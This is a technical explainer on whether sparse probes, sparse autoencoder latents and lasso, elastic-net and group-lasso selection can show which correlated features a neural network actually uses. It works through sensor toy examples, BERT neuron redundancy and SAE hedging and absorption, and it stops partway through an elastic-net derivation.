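# Sparse Probes and Correlated Features: Can Lasso, Elastic-Net and Group-Lasso Selection Show Which Features a Model Uses?

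## What it means for a model to use a feature

Sparse probing is a technique for locating information inside a neural network. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations of its neurons, and trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from only a handful of them. For example, the classifier might use five neurons, out of several thousand in a layer, to separate French text from everything else. The network may rely on those five neurons when it handles French, but the classifier's success isn't enough to establish that. Many neurons rise and fall together, so different sets of five can predict about equally well, and the network may depend on one of the other sets or on none of them.

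### Networks, regressions and probes

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The weights are fixed after training, while the intermediate numbers, called activations, vary with the input. A neuron is one slot in a layer that holds an activation, though usage varies a little. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which proposed sparse probing for large language models, looks only at units that come directly after the non-linear function. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) applies the word to any coordinate of a layer's output, which gives 9,216 neurons in the language model BERT (12 layers of 768 coordinates each, at one position in the text). The study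 trained sparse probes to tell AI-written text from human text. For each of six text generators, the probes repeatedly selected a set of 45 to 62 neurons.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, with only a few active on any one input. A latent is the amount of one such direction in the sum. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) takes apart a truthfulness probe using an SAE with 16,384 latents for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

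Inputs, neurons and latents all count below as candidate features, meaning variables that a researcher offers to a fitting procedure. (Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" differently, for a property of the input that a person would recognise, such as being Python code. Here such a property is a label.)

The fitting procedure is usually some form of linear regression. It predicts a quantity y as

b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp,

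where the x's are the candidate features and the b's are their coefficients. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the average squared gap between prediction and y as small as possible. The support is the set of features with non-zero coefficients. With ordinary least squares the support is nearly always everything, so sparse methods add a penalty or a hard limit that forces most coefficients to zero. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely two features follow a straight line when plotted against each other. To standardise a feature is to rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1.

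A probe is a simple classifier or regression of this kind, with activations as the x's and a labelled property as y. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the usual routine: collect labelled examples (say, words tagged with their part of speech), feed them to the network, store the activations, train the probe on the activations and labels, and check its accuracy on unseen examples. Gurnee and colleagues define a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients. With 9,216 neurons, there are about 5.5 × 10^17 possible supports of five neurons, so correlated neurons very likely produce several that are nearly tied for best.

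### Three meanings of "important"

Suppose two temperature sensors sit side by side on a machine, and their standardised readings, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.95. A network receives both readings and outputs x1. It does not use x2. We call this Example A, and in it we know exactly what the network does.

Adding a real-world label to the sensor example shows how the word "important" misleads. A part directly under the second sensor wears out with heat, and its wear y equals x2 plus random noise of variance 1. Which sensor is important for wear?

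In this example, different sets of features generate the label, predict it, and determine the network's output. Only x2 generates the label, because the temperature at the first sensor, x1, does not affect the wear. Both sensors predict the label: x2 by itself explains 50% of the variance in y, and x1 by itself explains 45%. The network's output depends only on x1, which it copies. The network's accuracy would not reveal this, because its output predicts wear with a mean squared error of 1.1, close to the best possible error of 1.0.

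In the rest of this analysis, a feature is predictive if it helps predict a label, whether or not the network depends on it, and used if the network's output depends on it. In the example, both sensors are predictive, but only x1 is used.

Statisticians have drawn part of this distinction before. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) separates a feature's importance to a particular fitted model from its importance in the process that generated the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction and sensibly argue that neither kind of importance is the right one for every application. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, because that is what they would have to change. A biologist who fits a model to gene expression in leukaemia patients wants to find genes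 worth testing in the laboratory, and another model that fits equally well would serve that purpose too.

The mortality data from Chen and colleagues also contain a real example like the unread sensor. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Body mass index correlates with the features the model did receive, so it carries information about the model's predictions, but the model cannot be using it because it was not an input.

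Like the loan applicant, interpretability research asks about one particular network, so it looks for the features that network uses. But most of the tools it borrowed from statistics were built for questions like the biologist's.

### Three things one can fit

The same regression software can answer quite different questions depending on what goes in as x and what goes in as y.

One can regress a real-world label on the inputs, such as wear on x1 and x2 in the sensor example. With enough data, the regression will correctly select x2, but this result provides no information about the network because the analysis doesn't involve it.

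A probe is trained on the network's own activations, but its labels still come from outside the network. Suppose the network in Example A has a hidden layer with two neurons, one holding a copy of x1 and the other a copy of x2, and the output depends only on the first. A probe for wear will rely more on the second neuron because it predicts wear better, even though it has no effect on the output. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, makes the same point about brains: information in a decodable format has no role in behaviour if the area that holds it does not pass it on. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), Antverg and Belinkov distinguish "encoded" from "used" information. Experiments on real language models, including theirs, find that models can encode information without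 using it.

There is also a more general reason not to infer use from a successful probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the activations a model like BERT computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. If that is right, we learn hardly anything about the network by finding the information in its activations, because the information was already in the sentence. A sparse linear probe is more informative because it shows that the information is in an accessible form and roughly where it is, but the next layer may still not use it.

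The remaining option is to fit a surrogate, a simple model whose y is the network's output. In Example A this means regressing the network's output on x1 and x2, without using wear. Of the three fits, only this one is fitted to the network's behaviour. It is also much easier than it looks.

### Why correlation alone does not defeat the surrogate

People often say that regression "cannot tell correlated variables apart". In Example A it can. For standardised inputs, least squares amounts to solving two equations:

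b1 + 0.95·b2 = 1
0.95·b1 + b2 = 0.95

The right-hand sides are the covariances of x1 and x2 with the output. Since the output is x1, they are 1 and 0.95. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.0975·b2 = 0, so b2 is exactly 0 and b1 is exactly 1. A sample in which the correlation were 0.93 or 0.97 would give the same coefficients, because only this pair fits every observation perfectly. The same holds for any linear network, provided no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

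This works because the output is free of noise and we can query the network at any inputs we choose. Being able to choose the inputs makes regression almost unnecessary. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that the weight of an input to a linear function is the change in output per unit change in that input. Here, moving x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 held at 0 changes the output by 1, while moving x2 from 0 to 1 with x1 held at 0 leaves the output unchanged.

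Very little of this survives outside the ideal case.

Noise makes it hard to tell correct coefficients from wrong ones when features are correlated. The correct coefficients (1, 0) and the wrong coefficients (0.5, 0.5) give predictions that differ by half of x1 − x2, and at correlation 0.95 that difference has a variance of only 0.025. Any difference is enough to rule out the wrong coefficients when the data are exact, but a modest sample will not reveal one this small when the noise has variance 1. World labels nearly always have such noise, and a researcher can reintroduce it into a surrogate by recording a language model's sampled answers instead of its probabilities. Penalties pull the solution away from (1, 0) even on perfect data, because they sacrifice some accuracy of fit for smaller coefficients. The direction of the pull depends on the penalty.

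Leaving out a feature is worse, because nothing in the fit looks wrong. If the researcher records only x2 and regresses the network's output on it, the coefficient is 0.95 and the regression explains 90% of the variance, even though the network doesn't use that sensor. Some omission is nearly unavoidable with real networks, because a probe on one layer leaves out the other layers, and a set of SAE latents leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

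If x2 were always identical to x1, there would be no unique answer, because every pair of coefficients that sums to 1 would fit perfectly, including (0, 1). More data of the same kind would not help, and the only way to tell the pairs apart would be to query the model with different values for x1 and x2.

Non-linearity is the deepest of these problems for neural networks, because a non-linear network has no single set of linear coefficients for the surrogate to recover. Suppose the network output the square of x1, and the two sensor readings followed a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The best linear surrogate would then give both sensors a coefficient of zero, even though x1 determines the output completely. Recovering a non-linear network's exact weights is a separate problem, and it is sometimes possible. Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,000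 parameters from about three million queries in under an hour, although they had to assume a known architecture, free choice of inputs, high-precision outputs and one specific kind of non-linear function. In general the problem is NP-hard, as *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) notes, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Interpretability researchers usually don't need to solve it, because they already have the weights.

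### Use as the result of an intervention

The usual definition of use relies on intervention, because neither prediction nor a good linear fit establishes whether a network uses a feature. A network uses a feature if changing the feature's value, while holding the other candidate features fixed, changes the network's output on the behaviour in question. In symbols, feature i is used if f(a, r) ≠ f(a′, r) for some pair of values a and a′ of that feature and some setting r of the other candidates.

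Chen and colleagues cite a corresponding rule for unused features, the "Dummy" axiom of Sundararajan and Najmi, under which a feature should get zero credit if changing it never alters the output, whatever values the other features take. The closest concept in philosophy is that of a direct cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable fixed. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Likewise, the sensor x2 tracks the network's output very closely, but changing x2 does not change the output.

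When the candidate features come from several layers, changing one while holding the others fixed can make a feature look unused when the model does use it. For example, a neuron in layer 3 may affect the output only through neurons in layer 4. If the layer-4 neurons are also candidates, holding them fixed blocks that effect, and the layer-3 neuron appears unused. Taking all candidates from a single layer avoids this problem. Otherwise, one has to consider the total effect of changing a feature, letting later layers respond. This can also miss a feature the model uses, because its effects along two routes can cancel, so that changing it alone does not change the output even though the network depends on it along each route.

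The definition also leaves three things for the researcher to settle, and different choices can give different verdicts on the same network.

The definition as it stands is all or nothing, so a feature with a weight of 0.001 counts as used just as much as one with a weight of 1. Applying it in practice requires a measure of effect and a threshold. In a non-linear network, the effect also depends on the values of the other features. If the output is x1 times x2, raising x1 by one unit changes the output by x2. The direction of the change can matter too. Suppose a network outputs 1 when either of two detectors is on, and the detectors always agree in natural data. Switching one on when both are off changes the output, but switching one off when both are on does not, because the other is still on. A researcher who only deleted features one at a time would therefore conclude that neither detector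 is used.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) counts one variable as depending on another if changing the second can alter the first "in a suitable context". This raises the question of which contexts are suitable. The query x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is harmless in a linear network. But with a correlation of 0.95, it makes the gap between the two sensors more than three standard deviations larger than usual, and a non-linear network may respond to an input so far outside the usual distribution in ways it never does in ordinary operation. One remedy, which the paper describes, is to set a variable only to values it takes on some other real input. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may still never occur.

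Finally, published criteria differ in the behaviour they measure, more than their shared vocabulary suggests. For Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a network uses the information it holds about a property if removing only that information makes its output worse at a given task on a given input. Antverg and Belinkov instead require a specific change: an intervention on the neurons for tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept" and not into a different verb. Tiwari and colleagues record whether the model's answer flips between "True" and "False", so their measure misses a feature that shifts the model's confidence without changing its answer.

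The choice of behaviour can even change which system the result is about. Blicharz and Grunwald copied the activations of their selected neurons from AI-written texts into the recorded activations of human-written texts and counted how often the classification changed. BERT has no output for AI authorship, so the classification came from a second probe that they had trained on BERT's activations. They therefore measured how much that probe depends on those neurons. Testing whether BERT itself uses them, for example to fill in a missing word, would require intervening inside BERT and measuring its own predictions.

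## Measuring correlation among inputs, neurons and learned features

Correlated features make a regression more sensitive to noise and penalties, so it helps to measure the correlation before fitting anything. This is easy with a neural network because the checks need only the features' values, not labels. A researcher can run the network on as much ordinary text as they like and record the activations.

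### Pairwise correlation, variance inflation and conditioning

The obvious first measurement is the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of features. For the two sensors in Example A, its only informative entry is the correlation between them, 0.95.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much that correlation increases the variance of a feature's estimated coefficient. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance explained by a linear regression on all the other candidates. For the sensors, R² is 0.95² = 0.9025, so the VIF is 1/0.0975, or about 10.3. With n observations and noise of variance σ², the least-squares coefficient of a standardised feature has a variance of about (σ²/n) × VIF. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is the square root of this variance, so a VIF of 10.3 makes standard errors about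 3.2 times larger than they would be without the correlation.

In the wear example, the noise has variance 1. With 100 readings, each coefficient would have a standard error of 0.10 if the sensors were uncorrelated, but at correlation 0.95 the standard error is 0.32. Reducing it to 0.10 at that correlation takes about 1,026 readings. The VIF only multiplies existing noise, so it does not affect the noise-free surrogate in Example A.

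A VIF describes one feature, while the condition number describes the whole set. It is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The sensors vary a lot in the direction where both readings rise together (variance 1.95) and very little in the direction where they move apart (variance 0.05), so the condition number is 39. The data therefore determine b1 + b2 well and b1 − b2 badly: the standard error of the difference is √39, or about 6.2, times that of the sum. Unfortunately, the difference is what we need to know to tell which sensor matters. (Some software reports the 6.2 as the condition number, because it works from the data matrix and not the correlation matrix.)

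### What pairwise correlations miss

A feature can be nearly redundant without being close to any single other feature. In Example B, a network outputs x1 + x2 and ignores a third input, x3. The inputs x1 and x2 are standardised and independent, and

x3 = (2/3)·x1 + (2/3)·x2 + (1/3)·e,

where e is independent noise of variance 1. This gives x3 a variance of 1 as well. The highest correlation in the matrix is 0.67, so someone looking for pairs above 0.8 would find nothing wrong. But x1 and x2 together explain 8/9 of the variance of x3, which gives x3 a VIF of 9, nearly as bad as the sensors. The VIFs of x1 and x2 are 5 each, and the condition number is 34.

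The mismatch between pairwise correlation and VIF gets worse as the number of features grows. For example, the sum of 100 independent standardised features, divided by 10, could be added as another candidate. Its correlation with each of the original features would be only 0.1, but its VIF would be infinite because it is an exact linear combination of them.

BERT's neurons have an exact dependence of this sort. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the layer's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each number by fixed amounts. Before the scaling and shifting, the numbers sum to zero, so any 767 of them determine the last one through a linear formula. If all 768 are candidates, each has an infinite VIF (or a very large one, because of rounding), even if the pairwise correlations are modest. An unpenalised linear probe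 on all 768 therefore has no unique set of coefficients.

Too little data can also inflate VIFs. With 9,984 neurons and 2,000 labelled sentences, the other neurons can reconstruct each neuron's activations perfectly in the sample, so every VIF is infinite whether or not the neurons are related. This is another reason to measure correlation on a large amount of unlabelled text.

### Clustering the neurons of BERT

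With thousands of neurons, the correlation matrix has tens of millions of entries, which clustering can summarise. The usual distance between two features is 1 − |correlation|. It ignores the sign because a neuron that always falls when another rises carries the same information. Hierarchical clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, stopping when no two are closer than a chosen threshold. With "average linkage", the distance between two groups is the mean distance over all pairs with one feature from each group.

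Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, did this for all 9,984 neurons of BERT-base, including the 768 in the embedding layer below its 12 main layers. They kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on those neurons. Four tasks involved labeling words, such as part-of-speech tagging, and seven involved judging sentences, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The results below are averages over all eleven tasks.

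| Distance threshold | Mean absolute correlation needed to merge | Neurons kept | Share removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | – | 9,984 | 0% | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8,072 | 19% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 51% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 72% | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 85% | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 659 | 93% | 72.5% |

The main result is that at a threshold of 0.7, the classifiers lost 85% of the neurons and essentially no accuracy. But the threshold is a distance, so at 0.7 two groups can merge when their mean absolute correlation is only 0.3. Many neurons in such a cluster are far from duplicates. Near-duplicates like the two sensors are much less common, since a threshold that requires a mean correlation of 0.9 removed only 19% of the neurons.

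The paper also reports removing 92% of the neurons of XLNet, a language model of similar size, without loss. That figure averages only the four word-labelling tasks, on which BERT also reaches 92%. Over all eleven tasks, the average is about 85% for both models, so they look about equally redundant by this measure.

To see where the correlated neurons sit, Dalvi and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 0.3. About 95% of the clusters lay within one layer or spanned neighbouring ones. A likely reason is that each layer adds an update to the numbers it receives, so many of them change little from one layer to the next. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found something similar in a more recent model, OLMo-2, where the vectors at most of the later layers were close to linear combinations of a few others. A probe that takes candidates from every layer will therefore face more multicollinearity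 than a probe on one layer. (One response is to select whole clusters instead of single neurons, which comes up later with stability testing.)

### Measurements on larger models

BERT-base has 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Most newer work measures how a layer's variance is spread across directions, rather than clustering neurons.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of activations in Llama-3.1-8B and models from several other families. Effective rank equals the number of dimensions when the variance is the same in every direction, and it falls as the variance concentrates in fewer directions. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between words, had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum. The figure was about 90% for the outputs of feed-forward layers,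 which process each word separately, and for the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs.

Effective rank can be high even when inputs are strongly correlated, so a figure of 90% doesn't rule out strong correlation. The two sensors score 75%, despite a VIF above 10. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest, is more informative. In the attention outputs of Llama's middle layer, about a quarter of the directions had a standard deviation less than 1% of the largest, which implies a condition number above 10,000. For activations in feed-forward layers, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the k-th largest eigenvalue as proportional to k^(−α), with α typically between 1.1 and 1.3 in LLaMA models. If that held across a layer of 10,000 neurons, the condition number would be between 25,000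 and 160,000. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 39 for the sensors, because the activations weren't standardised, and neurons with very different scales raise the ratio even when they are uncorrelated. But differences in scale probably don't account for all of it.

Classifiers can need only a small part of their input. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cut gte-Qwen2's text embeddings to 128 dimensions, 3.6% of the original number, and performance fell by about 0.8 points. The same cut lowered the performance of another model, E5-large, by about 13 points. In *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025), which used BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks, two dimensions did about as well as all of them on every task but two. Several different pairs did comparably well, so a sparse method that returned one of them would have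 been choosing among near-ties.

### Redundant for a classifier, or unused by the network

Dalvi and colleagues defined redundancy relative to a classifier trained on BERT's activations, and they removed neurons only from that classifier's input. The discarded neurons were still active inside BERT, where they helped to compute the ones that remained, so the result doesn't show that BERT can do without 85% of its neurons.

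In Example B, clustering can discard x1 and x2, the only two inputs that the network uses. The distance from x3 to each of them is 1/3, and the distance between them is 1. Clustering first joins x3 to one of them, say x1. The mean distance from x2 to that pair is then 2/3, so at the threshold of 0.7 all three inputs end up in one cluster, although x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. If the random draw keeps x3, a regression on x3 alone explains 89% of the variance in the network's output, so x1 and x2 look redundant. If it keeps x1 instead, a regression on x1 alone explains 50%.

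Wang and colleagues tested the network itself by removing all of a layer's activations, restoring them one direction at a time starting with the largest, and recording how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted text. To recover 99% of the lost performance, they had to restore 96.9% of the directions for the residual stream at the middle layer, but only 39.1% for attention outputs. The directions are combinations of neurons, so this test does not directly repeat the BERT experiment, but it suggests that a network can depend on nearly all of a space even when a classifier needs only a small fraction of it.

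Networks can have redundancy of their own, and finding it also takes an intervention. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. Neurons in a group need not be correlated, because the method groups them by influence and not by activation. Removing neurons from two of these groups revealed a difference in redundancy that a correlation matrix would not have shown. The first group has six neurons and makes the model, after "an", favour words that begin with a vowel. The researchers switched off the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are nearly always influential, and then removed members of the group. They measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which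 is 0 when nothing changes. Removing any single neuron left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about where it was with all six in place, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. In the second group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Why sparse autoencoders do not remove the problem

SAE latents don't necessarily avoid these problems. An SAE has to describe each activation vector with only a few latents, but its training doesn't require them to match the features the model represents. Training minimises squared reconstruction error, usually with some pressure to keep most latents at zero. When the model's features are correlated, latents that don't match them can score better on this objective than latents that do.

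*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes what happens when an SAE has too few latents. In the paper's simplest model, the SAE has one latent, and there are two true features, f1 and f2, with perpendicular directions and strength 1 when active. Suppose f2 is active only when f1 is, with f1 active alone on 20% of inputs, both active on 5%, and neither active on the rest.

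If the latent's direction is exactly f1, the SAE reconstructs the f1-only inputs perfectly and misses f2 whenever it appears. That is an error of 1 on 5% of inputs, or 0.050 on average. Now tilt the direction to 0.97·f1 + 0.23·f2. (For simplicity, this ignores the SAE's constant terms.) The error on f1-only inputs rises from 0 to 0.053, but the error when both features are active falls from 1 to 0.553. The average is

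0.20 × 0.053 + 0.05 × 0.553 = 0.038,

which is about 24% lower. So training favours the mixed latent, even though it is a worse description of f1. This is hedging: the latent represents two features imperfectly because that costs less than representing one perfectly. When the researchers trained an SAE on these data, its latent did contain f2, about a quarter as strongly as f1.

The latent can also mix features that are correlated without a strict hierarchy. When f2 was active on 20% of the inputs where f1 was active and 10% of the inputs where it wasn't, the latent mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty, but a penalty 100 times stronger prevented this. Swapping the percentages made the features negatively correlated, and the latent then contained a negative amount of f2, which a stronger penalty did not fix. Independent features caused no mixing. With a second latent, the SAE recovered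 both features in each of the correlated cases.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. If each old latent had represented only its own feature, adding new ones should have made no difference. On Gemma-2-2b, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents and found hedging in all of them, most severely in those with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, the new latent responded to links to CSS style sheets, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

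Adding latents won't solve the problem if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a model with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on an average input, and gave the SAE enough latents for all of them. When they limited it to 5 active latents per input, it learned mixtures of the features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had a higher error of 4.88. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error, as researchers commonly do, would therefore mean rejecting the correct SAE.

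The same pattern holds in larger simulations. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features and found that stronger correlation among the features improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly worse at detecting them. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), while ordinary probes trained with labels reached 0.974.

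Feature splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small SAE is spread over several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Splitting can be harmless, but it means a probe restricted to one latent may find only part of a feature.

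Absorption is harder to notice. In the same study, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S stayed off for the word "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The SAE could then represent the word with one active latent instead of two, which the sparsity pressure rewards. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent eliminated most of that latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. The researchers found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. Their explanation requires one feature to imply the other, as "short" implies "starts with S", but simulations in a LessWrong post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, also produced absorption when co-occurrence was imperfect, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Newer training methods,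 including one by Jin, Wang and colleagues in *C²R*, are designed to reduce splitting and absorption.

Absorption also makes the correlation matrix a less reliable check on latents. In the simulation from *A is for Absorption*, a general feature is active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one, so their correlation is 0.40. After absorption, the general latent is active on the 20% of inputs where the specific feature is absent, and the specific latent is active on the other 5%. The two latents are never active together, so their correlation is −0.11. A researcher who checked only the latents' activations would see two nearly unrelated candidates, even though both latents' directions contain the general feature.

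The overlap is visible in the two latents' directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in this simulation (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), even though the true features are perpendicular. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes using the average of such similarities over all pairs of latents to detect when an SAE has the wrong number of active latents. In simulations, this average was lowest at the correct number. On Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was sometimes so broad that the measure could rule out bad settings but not identify the best one.

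## How the lasso, elastic net and group lasso choose among correlated features

When candidates are correlated, many different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well, so the penalty largely decides which set the regression returns. The lasso, the elastic net and the group lasso all start from the same measure of error. For a target y and coefficients b, each one minimises

½ × average of (y − b·x)² + penalty(b).

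In Example A, the target is the network's output, x1. We can average over the whole population of sensor readings, which removes sampling error and leaves only the effect of the penalty.

The lasso, elastic net and group lasso differ in how they penalize splitting weight between two similar features. Suppose we can put a coefficient of 0.9 on one sensor or 0.45 on each of two. The sum of the absolute coefficients is 0.9 either way. The sum of the squared coefficients is 0.81 if we use one sensor and 0.405 if we split the weight. Splitting also reduces the length of the coefficient vector, which is the square root of that sum, from 0.90 to 0.64. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, so its penalty is the same either way. The elastic net penalizes both sums and the group lasso penalizes the length, so their penalties are smaller when the weight is split.

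### The lasso

The lasso penalty is

λ1·(|b1| + |b2| + … + |bp|),

where λ1 sets its strength. To see why it makes some coefficients exactly zero, picture a plane with b1 on one axis and b2 on the other. Points with the same penalty form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and points with the same prediction error form an ellipse around the least-squares solution. The lasso solution is where a diamond and an ellipse just touch. They often touch at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression, which penalises only the squared coefficients, has circles instead of diamonds. Circles have no corners, so ridge regression almost never produces an exact zero.

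In Example A, the ellipses are about six times as long as they are wide. Their long axis is parallel to one of the diamond's edges, along which one coefficient rises as the other falls by the same amount. The error therefore changes slowly along that edge. Where the coefficients sum to 0.9, the mean squared error is 0.01 at (0.9, 0), 0.035 at the midpoint and 0.10 at (0, 0.9). The lasso reaches the correct corner, (0.9, 0), but the error there is lower by only a small margin compared with the output's variance of 1.

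The same idea gives a test for each coefficient. Call the part of y that the coefficients fail to predict the residual, and let cj be the covariance between feature j and the residual. A small increase in bj reduces the error at rate cj. If bj is zero or positive, the increase also raises the penalty at rate λ1. At the solution, neither change can outweigh the other, so

cj = λ1 × (sign of bj) if bj ≠ 0,
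|cj| ≤ λ1 if bj = 0.

A feature stays out if its covariance with the residual is too small to pay for a coefficient.

Take λ1 = 0.1 in Example A and guess that b2 = 0. The first condition then says that 1 − b1 = 0.1, so b1 is 0.9 and the residual is 0.1·x1. The covariance of x2 with this residual is 0.095, just under 0.1, which confirms the guess. The lasso solution is (0.90, 0). In fact, for any λ1 between 0 and 1 the solution is (1 − λ1, 0), because the covariance of x2 with the residual is always 0.95·λ1. With exact data, then, the lasso finds the used sensor at every strength of penalty and only underestimates its coefficient. (This depends on the example. With other patterns of correlation, including Example B, the lasso can select an unused feature even from perfect data.)

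### Ties and the limit on how many features the lasso can select

If x2 were an exact copy of x1, the conditions would require only that b1 + b2 = 0.9 and that neither coefficient be negative. The solutions would be (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and every point on the line between them.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that tied lasso solutions all make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute coefficients, and that no two of them give a feature opposite signs. But they can have different supports. In one example with five observations and ten features, the target was −x1 + x2 + x3, and x4 was exactly the average of x2 and x3. Two algorithms for the same lasso problem returned different supports, one with x4 and one without. Over all the solutions, the coefficient of x2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.87, that of x3 from 0 to 0.62, and that of x4 from 0 to 1.25. So a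 solution can leave out x3, even though x3 helped generate the target, but no solution leaves out both x3 and x4.

Exact ties like this are rare with continuous data. Tibshirani shows that if the features come from a continuous distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one, even when there are more features than observations. A tie requires a second set of coefficients that gives the same predictions and has the same sum of absolute values. An exact linear dependence, like the one that layer normalisation creates among BERT's neurons, allows the same predictions but usually not the same sum. Ties are more likely with discrete features. For example, if a researcher records SAE latents only as on or off, two of them may agree on every sentence in a small sample.

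A unique solution can still be the wrong one, and it can change completely from one sample to the next.

When there are more features than observations, a unique lasso solution also has at most n non-zero coefficients, where n is the number of observations. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, considered this a serious flaw for gene studies, which often measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 samples. In interpretability, a lasso probe trained on 200 labelled sentences can select at most 200 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, however many carry the information. Researchers usually want far fewer, so the limit seldom matters, but it is one reason not to treat the number of selected neurons as the number the network uses.

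### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to remove this limit and to keep correlated features together. It adds a squared penalty to the lasso's:

λ1·(|b1| + … + |bp|) + (λ2/2)·(b1² + … + bp²).

In the two-feature picture, the diamond keeps its corners but its edges bulge outwards. The corners still allow exact zeros, while the bulge favours solutions that share weight between features. The conditions become

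cj − λ2·bj = λ1 × (sign of bj) if bj ≠ 0,
|cj| ≤ λ1 if bj = 0.

The solution is unique whenever λ2 is above zero, and identical features get identical coefficients. In the lecture slides *Stability and the elastic net*, Breheny shows that two identical features each get a coefficient of (1 − λ1)/(2 + λ2) in his example. The same formula applies to Example A if the second sensor is an exact copy of the first. With λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.5, each sensor would get a coefficient of 0.36.

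At the actual correlation of 0.95, the same settings give two equations:

1.5·b1 + 0.95·b2 = 0.9
0.95·b1 + 1.5·b2 = 0.85

The solution is about (0.40, 0.31), so x2, the sensor that the network does not use, now has 44% of the total weight. Even a very weak squared penalty is enough to include x2. With λ1 at 0.1, its coefficient becomes non-zero once λ2 exceeds 0.006.

This happens because the squared penalty has the most effect where the data are least informative. Adding λ2 = 0.5 makes relatively little difference to the variance of 1.95 in the direction where the readings rise together, but it is ten times the variance of 0.05 in the direction where they move apart. As a result, the gap b1 − b2 falls from its correct value of 1 to 0.05/0.55, about 0.09.

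#### The elastic net as a lasso with invented data

Zou and Hastie also showed that the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso on a larger data set. They add one invented observation per feature, in which that feature equals √λ2, every other feature is 0, and the target is 0. With X as the table of features and I as the p × p identity matrix, the enlarged data are

X* = (X stacked on √λ2·I) / √(1 + λ2)
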